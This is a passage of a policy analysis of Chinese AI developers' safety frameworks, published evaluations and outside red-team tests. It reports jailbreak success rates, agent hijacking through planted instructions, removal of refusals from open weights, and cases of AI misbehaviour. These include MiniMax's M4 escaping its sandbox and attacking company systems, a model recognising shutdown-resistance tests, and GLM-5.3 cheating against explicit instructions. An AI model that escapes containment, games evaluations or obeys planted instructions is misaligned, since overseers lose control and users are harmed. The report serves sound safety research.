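The least charitable explanation is that the promises were empty. Signing required no sacrifice, it put a young company like Zhipu (now Z.ai) on the same list as Google and OpenAI, and missing the deadline brought no obvious penalty. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has since endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Z.ai was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's index whose leader signed. Yet by November 2026 it reportedly wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Zhang may be sincere and feel that he can't stop alone, but his signature has had no visible effect on what his company is trying to build.

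Another explanation is that Chinese companies answer to regulators and see little use in regulating themselves in public. Singer points out that a ministry's backing gives the December 2024 commitments more weight than a purely private pledge would have. In 2019 and 2020, working groups from the same industry alliance drew up recommendations and a self-discipline pledge that became a foundation for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies also help to write official guidance. TC260 drafted its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, with companies and research institutes and under the direction of the internet regulator. A company that expects its obligations to come from official guidance has less reason to write its own framework.

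This fits Alibaba well, and DeepSeek before December 2026. It is much less convincing for Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, which had specifically agreed to publish. The Seoul text even allowed for close relations with the state by letting signatories share sensitive details with their home governments and leave them out of the public version. Waiting for regulators is also only as safe as the regulations are. The Future of Life Institute's panel criticised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for "passive deference to regulation", and one reviewer described a strategy of relying completely on government guidance for highly advanced AI as "complete passivity".

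DeepSeek's new policy also counts against the idea that Chinese companies see no use in public commitments, since DeepSeek published one despite answering to the same regulators as its rivals. DeepSeek may have written it with foreign readers in mind. The policy's four areas of risk are nearly identical to those in the document Anthropic uses to comply with European and Californian law, and it calls them "systemic risk", the European term. But DeepSeek also drew on Chinese work, taking categories of red lines from a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. So far, a Chinese developer's signature on a voluntary pledge has been a poor guide to what it will do. DeepSeek never agreed to publish a safety framework but has now published a summary of one, while the three developers that did agree apparently have not.

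## What safety testing do Chinese developers publish?

Under its December 2026 policy, DeepSeek must state in the model card of each future release which risks it evaluated and why it decided to release the model, according to ChinaTechNews. A model card describes a new model's abilities, limits and test results. The rule would be a change, because Chinese developers have released most of their models without publishing any safety results.

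Many of the safety test results Chinese developers have published show only how often a model refuses harmful requests. Dangerous-capability evaluations matter more for open-weight models, because users can train these models to stop refusing.

### What came with the main releases

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 with a technical report that described training the model to be harmless but gave no safety test results. It published results almost eight months later, on 17 September, in a long supplement to the peer-reviewed version of the paper in Nature. DeepSeek had tested R1's answers to harmful requests in dozens of languages, with and without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. It rated the model's safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and better with the filters on DeepSeek's hosted service.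 It also admitted that a jailbroken R1 could produce workable plans for making explosives. The supplement included no measurements of how much R1 could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The public warning in 2025 that DeepSeek's models might copy themselves to other machines came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, DIGITIMES reported that September.

DeepSeek went further with V4, though again late. According to it-daily's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), it released an updated V4 Pro on 13 August 2026 with a brief note on its website about "significantly improved agentic capabilities", then removed the note. The same article singled out the model's skill at finding security flaws. Concordia AI published the results of a proper test of that skill on 26 November, 105 days after the release, in its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026).

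DeepSeek commissioned this assessment from Concordia AI, which designed and ran the tests. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and compares the model with its April predecessor, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. Paying for an assessment on these terms was a considerable step, because by Anthropic's count no leading Chinese lab had published an evaluation of chemical or biological risks as of 2025.

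However, Concordia AI had much less access than METR now has at Anthropic. It could only send the model requests and read the replies, so it could not examine how DeepSeek had trained the model. Because of the delay, outsiders also could not use the results to judge the model when DeepSeek released it. Concordia AI found the model less dangerous than the best open-weight models in every area it tested. Under DeepSeek's new policy, that result would put V4 Pro in the lowest tier, L1, which requires no red-line analysis.

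Z.ai reported more safety test results for GLM-5.3 than for the previous version of the model, GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, noted that Z.ai had reported no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, safeguards or agent security, which includes how well an AI agent resists instructions planted by an attacker. The model card for GLM-5.3 does give cyber results. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that GLM-5.3 came closest of all Chinese releases up to mid-September to having a published evaluation of cyber or biological capabilities. But Z.ai has not published a safety framework, so readers can't tell what score would make the company consider a model too dangerous to release.

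Moonshot, by contrast, has moved toward publishing less. Its July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 compared how well the model and three other open-weight models resisted harmful requests, but it released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation. Kimi K3, a far larger model, came out in July 2026, within the period Antipov describes, so by mid-September Moonshot had published nothing for it that came as close to a dangerous-capability evaluation as the GLM-5.3 card.

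In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about misalignment in its models, but the institute's reviewers still gave the company a failing grade on risk assessment.

In December 2026, MiniMax published the most alarming results that any Chinese developer has released about its own model. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times article, describes what MiniMax found while testing and training its new model, M4. The model broke modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly reported breaks. It also combined several software flaws to escape from its sandbox (an isolated test environment) and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, so the company strengthened its defences. MiniMax says it has kept some of M4's capabilities out of the general release.

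These disclosures also advertise the model. A company that sells AI for programming benefits commercially from showing that its model is exceptionally good at finding flaws, so developers are probably more willing to publish cyber results than other dangerous-capability results. A high score on helping someone grow a pathogen would attract few customers, so published tests for biological risks are a better sign that a developer will make sacrifices for safety. The clearest Chinese example is the assessment that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI.

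### The study of 857 releases

*Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, which SemiAnalysis published on 8 October 2026, reports that only nine of 857 Chinese releases had safety results by launch. The nine companies it covers are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

According to Antipov, the study counted only specific published results for an identifiable version of a model. They could concern harmful answers, attempts to get round safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. China Economic Review and Antipov between them give most of the breakdown, and subtraction supplies the rest:

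| Published safety material | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Test results at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Test results after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Test results, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| No matching test results, but apparently some other safety disclosure | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

When developers published safety results after launch, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. The study counted nine documents available by launch as containing safety results, but only four described how safely the model behaved. Only three documents included tests of cyber or biological capabilities.

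The headline figure is a poor measure of how developers treat their most powerful models. The nine companies released 857 models, about 95 each, and most of those can't have been frontier models. A small translation model has little need for a biological weapons test, and in 2021, the first year of the count, few developers anywhere were running such tests. The figure for reasoning models, 93% of which had no published results, is more informative because these models are newer and generally more capable.

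Neither China Economic Review nor Antipov reports an equivalent count for Western developers, so the study shows that Chinese developers publish very little, but not how much less than their Western rivals. Google, Meta and Mistral also release many small models and variants, and counting every one would lower the Western rate too. Western developers sometimes publish late as well. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) is dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the model's launch, which is also the median delay in the Chinese sample. The card did include outside testing of cyber capabilities. It reported that Grok 4 was a significant improvement on earlier models but still fell short of a human professional at carrying out a complete attack.

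### How the AI Safety Index compares companies

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index compares Chinese and Western developers directly, though it covers only nine companies. It uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected model cards, research papers, benchmark results and other public material up to 3 June, and surveyed the companies to fill gaps. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The experts include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. The published scores average their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The individual grades are confidential.

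Two of the six areas are particularly useful here. "Risk assessment" concerns tests that companies have actually carried out on their current flagship models. It covers:

- whether they test for dangerous capabilities, and how hard they try to draw those capabilities out;
- whether they run trials to see if people do better at a dangerous task with the model's help;
- whether outsiders test the model before release or review the company's own tests;
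- whether they pay people who report weaknesses.

"Current harms" draws partly on standard safety benchmarks, and also covers matters such as privacy, serious incidents and military use.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | Yes |
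| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

All three Chinese companies in the index failed on risk assessment, as did Mistral, and xAI nearly failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored well above the other six companies overall, but even they earned only a C+ for their testing. Those top three are all Western, but Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher overall than xAI and Mistral, so whether a company is Western or Chinese is not a reliable guide to its safety testing.

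The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. Z.ai and Alibaba came just behind Google DeepMind and ahead of Meta on current harms, where outsiders can run many of the tests themselves. They did far worse on risk assessment, where the reviewers needed evidence from the company. Part of the Chinese companies' failure there may reflect secrecy rather than missing tests. But the two areas measure different things, and a model that scores well on a standard safety benchmark may never have been seriously tested for biological risks.

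The survey could also have skewed the comparison, because companies that answered could get credit for work they had not otherwise made public. It included six questions about outside testing before release and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer. That can't explain the whole pattern, though, because Z.ai did answer and still got an F for risk assessment.

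Some of the evidence is also out of date. The institute stopped collecting evidence before the release of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the August version of DeepSeek V4, and well before DeepSeek published its policy. DeepSeek's grade for risk assessment would probably be higher today. OpenAI and Anthropic have since given outside evaluators much closer access, so their grades might be higher too, and the gap between them and DeepSeek has not necessarily narrowed.

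Small differences in the scores mean little, since one slightly stricter reviewer could have erased Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba. The reviewers attributed the three Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own leadership.

### Tests that companies keep to themselves

SemiAnalysis found no disclosure for 813 releases, but China Economic Review notes that the companies may have tested those models privately. Some private testing probably takes place, because developers have to assemble evidence for the internet regulator before they launch a public service. According to Compliance Week, 346 generative AI services had filed with the regulator by April 2025. Those tests mostly concern what a chatbot may say. MiniMax's account of M4 is stronger evidence of private work on severe risks, since the company could hardly have described the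 model's attacks on its own systems without monitoring it closely. DeepSeek's policy also requires the staff who evaluate safety to be organisationally independent of those who manage releases, which suggests that it has, or is building, a standing team for the work.

Chinese companies may run safety tests without publishing the results. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, told DIGITIMES that American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk reports partly because this helps them raise money. Chinese companies tend to avoid publicising risks, she said, because regulators and investors are reluctant to accept a model known to be risky. If she is right, comparing how much companies publish probably overstates the difference between the two countries' spending on testing.

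An outsider still can't give a company credit for tests it keeps private, because a test's value depends heavily on how the company ran it. If a model refuses to attack a practice network, a careless tester may record that it is incapable, when it might have succeeded if someone had trained away the refusals. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, or score well because the questions were in its training data. Concordia AI checked its records for all of these problems and found that V4 Pro often recognised some well-known tests, including one of whether a model resists being shut down, so it advised caution about those results. If DeepSeek had run the same test privately and announced only that the model had passed, no one outside could have known of the problem.

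Testers also need to say which model they tested. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports a result from CAICT, the government think tank that presented the Chinese safety commitments in 2025. When testers tried to induce one Chinese reasoning model to misbehave, its rate of harmful output rose by 200%. CAICT did not name the model, so users could not take precautions and the developer faced no public pressure to fix it.

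Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers around the world, and its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* points out that developers' assessments of their own models lack common standards and independent checks. But a published method at least lets others repeat a test or find its flaws. A developer that wants its rivals to match its safety spending has to show them enough to believe the spending is real, and even thorough tests can't do that if they are kept private.

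DeepSeek's future model cards may only partly meet that need. The company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it has not committed to publishing its full analyses of how far its most capable models stay below the red lines. Readers would learn which risks DeepSeek considered, but perhaps not how close a model came to being too dangerous to release.

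## How well do the safeguards on Chinese models hold up in outside tests?

Between September 2025 and October 2026, government institutes, a rival company and independent researchers tested the safeguards on models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. The newer models usually refused plainly harmful requests. Testers who tried to get round the safeguards mostly succeeded, although Z.ai's GLM-5.2 held up better than the others. American models did much better where testers ran the same attacks on them, partly because they have protections that a downloaded model lacks.

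A downloaded copy keeps only the refusals trained into its weights (model-level safeguards), not the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers (service-level safeguards).

### DeepSeek's R1 and V4 Pro

On 30 September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The most secure DeepSeek model was R1-0528, an updated version of R1. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

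CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro did no better under attack in May 2026. For *Security Stress Test*, a report for the research organisation FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested it with requests about terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request, but three kinds of attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. When answering under attack, the model kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

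FAR.AI ran these tests through DeepSeek's own programming interface, so they are better evidence of the company's effort than tests on a downloaded copy would be. DeepSeek already had filters on its hosted service for R1. Either those filters did not cover V4 Pro's programming interface or they did not stop the attacks. One of the jailbreaks had been circulating on social media since the time of an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4 Pro. A company working hard to prevent misuse would probably have dealt with an attack that was already public.

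FAR.AI did not test any other model, so its figures can't show how an American model would have coped with the same attacks.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI had more mixed results with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, covers four kinds of test:

- Malicious cyber requests. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
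- Exploit development. An exploit is code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. CAISI set ten tasks of this kind without stating a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 never refused.
- Sensitive biology. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of these questions than the other Chinese models tested, but it answered many more than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.
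- Agent hijacking. None of the 31 publicly available attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also withstood custom-built attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American models.

This is a much better record than DeepSeek's. It suggests that Z.ai put some work into refusals and agent security, though it published no results for either.

The good result on hijacking may have a commercial explanation. Hijacking harms the customer using the agent, so a company that sells agents has a reason to prevent it whether or not it cares about wider risks. GLM-5.2 did worse than the American models on biology, where Z.ai had less to gain from making the model refuse, because dangerous answers mostly threaten people who aren't its customers.

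The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated corporate network, and it completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

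The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps in the same test, but the institutes had switched off those models' service-level safeguards to measure their capabilities. The assessment therefore shows that K3 was less capable than the best American models and that its own safeguards did not intervene. It did not test whether the public versions of the American models would have refused. The institutes called their work preliminary and tested only cyber risks.

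### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August 2026. On 17 September CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could bypass the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards on.

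*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic tried three methods 50 times each, with success rates of 64%, 92% and 100%. The comparison with Claude is direct only for the first method, which Claude refused. The other two could not be tried on Claude because they need a kind of access that Anthropic does not give its users. With only 50 attempts, the first method's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 76%, but even 50% would be a serious weakness.

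The 100% rate came from a copy of the model that Anthropic had altered to remove its refusals. It refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the release.

The security company Irregular tested Z.ai's official release of GLM-5.3, unaltered, on 13 attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In a separate test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach the right answers. This failure differs from helping an attacker because the model disobeyed the person in charge of it.

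Z.ai says it gave GLM-5.3 several layers of protection. Baptista and Chen reported in August that these included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. A downloaded copy would probably keep only the training. Anthropic's statement that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" may therefore be fair for the downloaded model but too harsh for the hosted service.

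By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays this point from Nathan Lambert, who argues that it weakens the case for banning open models. This is somewhat reassuring, but victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time to discover and investigate an attack.

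### Comparing open and closed models

Chinese models are clearly easier to misuse than American ones when both are tested as the public can get them. The American models come with service-level safeguards, and the downloaded Chinese ones do not. CAISI kept this difference in place when it compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of Opus and GPT-5.5, which is the right approach for finding out which model is easiest to misuse.

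CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers rather than through Z.ai's service, and it warns that tests of the service might give different results, especially for safeguards. Some of the gap in biology may therefore come from filters on the American services, and Z.ai could have similar filters that CAISI's test would have missed. To compare how much effort developers made, a tester would have to compare hosted services with each other, or downloadable models with each other.

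Western open-weight models are the fairest comparison for a downloaded Chinese model. CAISI's 2025 study included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but NIST gives only a single jailbreak figure for the American models as a group. A low rate for the group suggests that gpt-oss held up reasonably well, if CAISI tested it for jailbreaks, but doesn't show how it compared with DeepSeek's models. If gpt-oss resisted jailbreaks much better than they did, open weights would not fully excuse DeepSeek's weaker resistance.

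Users can remove refusals from open-weight models, whether Chinese or Western, so even strong refusals protect only against people who don't alter the model. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place and tested only different ways of asking, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Test results also depend on the tester's set-up, which can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. At first the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, far below GLM-5.2. The institute then found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted any code for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings, the average rose to 8.34, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*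 (2026).

This was a test of capability, but tests of safeguards have the same weakness. A successful attack shows that a safeguard can be bypassed, but an attack may fail only because the tester chose the wrong one. Outside tests therefore give stronger evidence that Chinese safeguards fail than that American ones are strong.

### Who ran the tests

Several of these testers had something to gain from bad results for Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results, so these models' failures are especially likely to become public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is responsible for both testing AI models and promoting American ones. When CAISI released its DeepSeek study, he said it showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

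CAISI's later work does not look like propaganda, though. It reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking and public jailbreaks fairly well, which is favourable to the model's developer, Z.ai. It also described its methods in enough detail for other testers to criticise them.

Anthropic has a more direct interest, because GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to Claude. Vonk points out that Anthropic profits if readers conclude that closed models are safer. Anthropic's figures are still useful, but the way it describes them calls for some caution, as the comparison with Claude shows.

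Testers with different interests have confirmed some of these findings. On ExploitBench, the Japanese institute gave GLM-5.3 a score of 8.34, which is close to the 8.70 that Z.ai published and somewhat below CAISI's 9.8, which used the best of three attempts at each task. American testers therefore did not exaggerate GLM-5.3's cyber skill. The agreement also suggests that Z.ai reported its own score honestly.

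Chinese organizations have also reported weak safeguards. CAICT found them in a reasoning model it did not name, and DeepSeek, which had no reason to exaggerate its own model's failings, found them in a jailbroken R1.

### Do weak safeguards mean low spending?

None of these tests measured money, staff or computing power. They measured results, and a developer can get poor results for several reasons.

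DeepSeek may have spent very little on safeguards. The strongest evidence is that it failed to stop a jailbreak that was already public, even though it controlled the service that FAR.AI tested.

The developer may also have concluded that safeguards built into the model are a poor use of money. If outsiders can remove the refusals from an open-weight model within days, a developer could reasonably prefer to spend on testing before release or on its hosted service. That would excuse weak refusals in a downloaded model, but it makes publishing the weights harder to defend.

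Alternatively, the developer may want the model to help with exploits, since the same exploit can show a company that its software is unsafe or let a criminal break in. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai meant its safeguards to allow authorised security testing, and that it presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Z.ai argued that small security teams should have advanced tools for cyber-defence. On this view, a model that never refuses an exploit task is working as intended, at least when nobody has stated a malicious purpose. This argument does not justify V4 Pro's detailed help with requests about weapons and terrorism.

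Z.ai may also have been short of money. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, so the $25 million that the Astral Codex Ten essay allowed for a large company's safety testing would have taken almost a quarter of it. But investors valued Z.ai at about $65 billion by July 2026, so lack of money is a weaker excuse for GLM-5.3 than for earlier models.

Good test results don't prove high spending, since labs can copy published methods cheaply. V4 Pro refused every direct request in FAR.AI's test but complied with almost all of them under attack, which suggests that its safety training was shallow.

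The tests give direct evidence of one thing developers give up for safety, which is usefulness. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, so Z.ai gave up less usefulness on biology than the American developers, at least in the downloaded version. Developers lose almost no legitimate business by refusing openly criminal requests, which may help explain why Chinese models do well on such requests.

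### The trend from 2025 to 2026

| Model | Tester and date of report | How the safeguards did | American models in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | CAISI, September 2025 | Answered 94% of malicious requests under attack | Answered 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | FAR.AI, May 2026 | Refused all direct requests; failed 98–100% of the time under attack | None tested |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Refused most malicious cyber requests, even under attack; refused no exploit tasks | Answered fewer sensitive biology questions |
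| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Did not stop exploit development or simulated attacks | Service-level safeguards switched off |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Failed 64–100% of the time under attack | Claude refused the one method that could be tried on it |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular, October 2026 | Refused none of 13 attack scenarios | Not reported |

The table doesn't show steady progress. DeepSeek's safeguards failed almost every time in both 2025 and 2026, although the requests and attacks were different. GLM-5.3 did worse in testing than GLM-5.2, but Anthropic tested it with stronger methods than the public jailbreaks CAISI used on GLM-5.2, including one that altered the model. The results therefore don't show whether Z.ai's safeguards got worse, stayed the same or improved slightly. The Kimi K3 assessment gives no refusal rate, so it doesn't show whether Moonshot's safeguards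 have improved.

Resistance to hijacking is the best sign of progress. In 2025 DeepSeek's most secure model was far easier to hijack than American ones, but in 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 withstood every public attack that CAISI tried. Because the models came from different companies, the change may reflect Z.ai's work and not be evidence about DeepSeek's.

The rise in capability is much clearer. In the Japanese institute's corrected test, GLM-5.2 scored 3.37 out of 16, and GLM-5.3, released about two months later, scored 8.34. GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced stage of an attack on eight of the 41 flaws, compared with one for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. On 2 October, after testing GLM-5.2, the institute had reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It published the GLM-5.3 results four weeks later.

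*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, also found a narrowing gap. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched the cyber capabilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In September, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models.

In 2025, R1 had a weak safeguard but only modest skill at cyberattacks. GLM-5.3 has the same weakness, and it nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, building complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts compared with Mythos Preview's 56. If Chinese developers had kept their safeguards at the 2025 standard, the danger from misuse would have grown with each generation of models. To prevent that, they would have had to spend more on safeguards or hold back more of what they built.

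## Has any Chinese developer given something up for safety?

At least two have, though neither appears to have given up much. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at cyberattacks. In October, Moonshot launched a Kimi model that it had deliberately made worse at cyberattacks.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company would publish the weights two weeks later, after testing the model and strengthening its controls. In the model card, Z.ai explained the delay by saying that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. On ExploitGym, a test of exploit-writing, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks with a six-hour limit for each, while GLM-5.2 solved 39. The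 two models share a base, so the whole improvement came from post-training.

Z.ai had been trying to improve the model, though. According to Axios, it specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The company may still have been surprised by how much the model improved.

In *GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier*, Nathan Lambert (2026) quotes Z.ai's plan to release the model in stages. Selected security partners would test it first, then more users would get access, and the weights would be released last. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public, even though it had added screening, monitoring and refusal training.

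Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese lab was "publicly justifying a delayed open release of model weights with safety considerations". He took it as a sign that Chinese developers were getting more sophisticated at managing the risks of open weights, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). His claim covers only public justifications, so other Chinese labs may have delayed models for safety without saying so.

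### What two weeks cost

The delay probably cost Z.ai very little. Lambert wrote on launch day that subscribers to the company's coding plan could already use GLM-5.3. If so, Z.ai was earning money from the model throughout the delay, but Axios reported that only selected security partners had access.

Lambert also mentions reports that Z.ai's revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year. Two weeks of revenue at that rate is about $38 million, a rough upper limit on the sales it could have lost. The actual loss must be far lower, because Z.ai kept selling its older models and apparently this one too. The delay may even have brought in some business, because no other company could host GLM-5.3 until the weights were public, and anyone who wanted it had to buy access from Z.ai.

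Z.ai's two-week wait is also close to an ordinary gap between launching a model and publishing its weights. UK AISI and CAISI noted that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, eleven days later. If Wagner is right, no Chinese lab had yet publicly cited safety as the reason for such a gap.

Lambert estimates that Z.ai usually releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and he thinks this speed is probably the main reason Chinese labs keep up. If so, a long period of testing before release would hurt Z.ai badly. The GLM-5.3 delay was hardly a test of this, because customers could apparently use the model at once and Z.ai's engineers were free to work on the next one.

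Z.ai's shares fell nearly 4% on the day of the announcement, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. There is no sign that the delay caused the drop. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, the analyst eWeek quotes, was worried about the company's running costs and losses.

Z.ai may have given up a little usefulness as well. A few anonymous users on Hugging Face complained that GLM-5.3 refused more requests than GLM-5.2. But one of them said the refusals used exactly the same language as Claude's. If so, they may have come from training on Claude's answers rather than from a decision by Z.ai to be more careful.

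### Could any result have stopped the release?

As far as the public record shows, Z.ai made the decision alone. It chose the security partners and announced the release date for the weights before the evaluation was over. It wrote that it would publish them "once the necessary safety evaluations and release preparations are complete", but did not say what it would do if the results were bad. It also had no published safety framework, so it was not bound by any threshold. Z.ai might still have postponed the release if a partner had found something alarming.

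Outsiders also can't judge what Z.ai's delay achieved, according to Patrick Cornelißen's (2026) article for the German site KIberblick, *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*. He still thinks it newsworthy that a company known for fast releases delayed one because of cyber risk. Weak results in later outside tests suggest that Z.ai strengthened the downloadable model only modestly, if at all.

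Defenders could have used the two-week delay as a head start. On launch day, Z.ai opened a disclosure site and said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high. But Z.ai had found those flaws before the delay began, so they don't show that the delay helped.

Z.ai treated a smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3-Flash, differently, letting anyone download it as soon as it came out on 27 August, a day before the full model's weights. Z.ai does not seem to have explained why. Flash has 320 billion parameters to the full model's 753 billion, so it is probably less capable, and by then Z.ai had nearly finished its checks on the larger model. But far more people can run Flash. Even the most heavily compressed version of the full model needs 217 gigabytes of memory, and Cornelißen considers Flash the more practical choice for most teams. If Flash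 kept much of the larger model's hacking skill, it deserved at least as much caution.

### The licence

Flash has the standard MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with it. The full model's licence is similar but adds one condition. A company that sells access to AI models must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially if the company and its affiliates together have revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

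Such a review could do some good, because large cloud companies serve many customers and Z.ai could insist that they screen requests as it does. But smaller hosting companies are exempt, and so is anyone who runs the model privately, as a careful attacker would. The condition also gives Z.ai a say over whether its largest potential competitors can sell its model, so it has commercial value whatever its effect on safety. Z.ai may give up some distribution if the large cloud companies refuse the review, but nobody has reported how much.

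### Other reasons to be cautious in public

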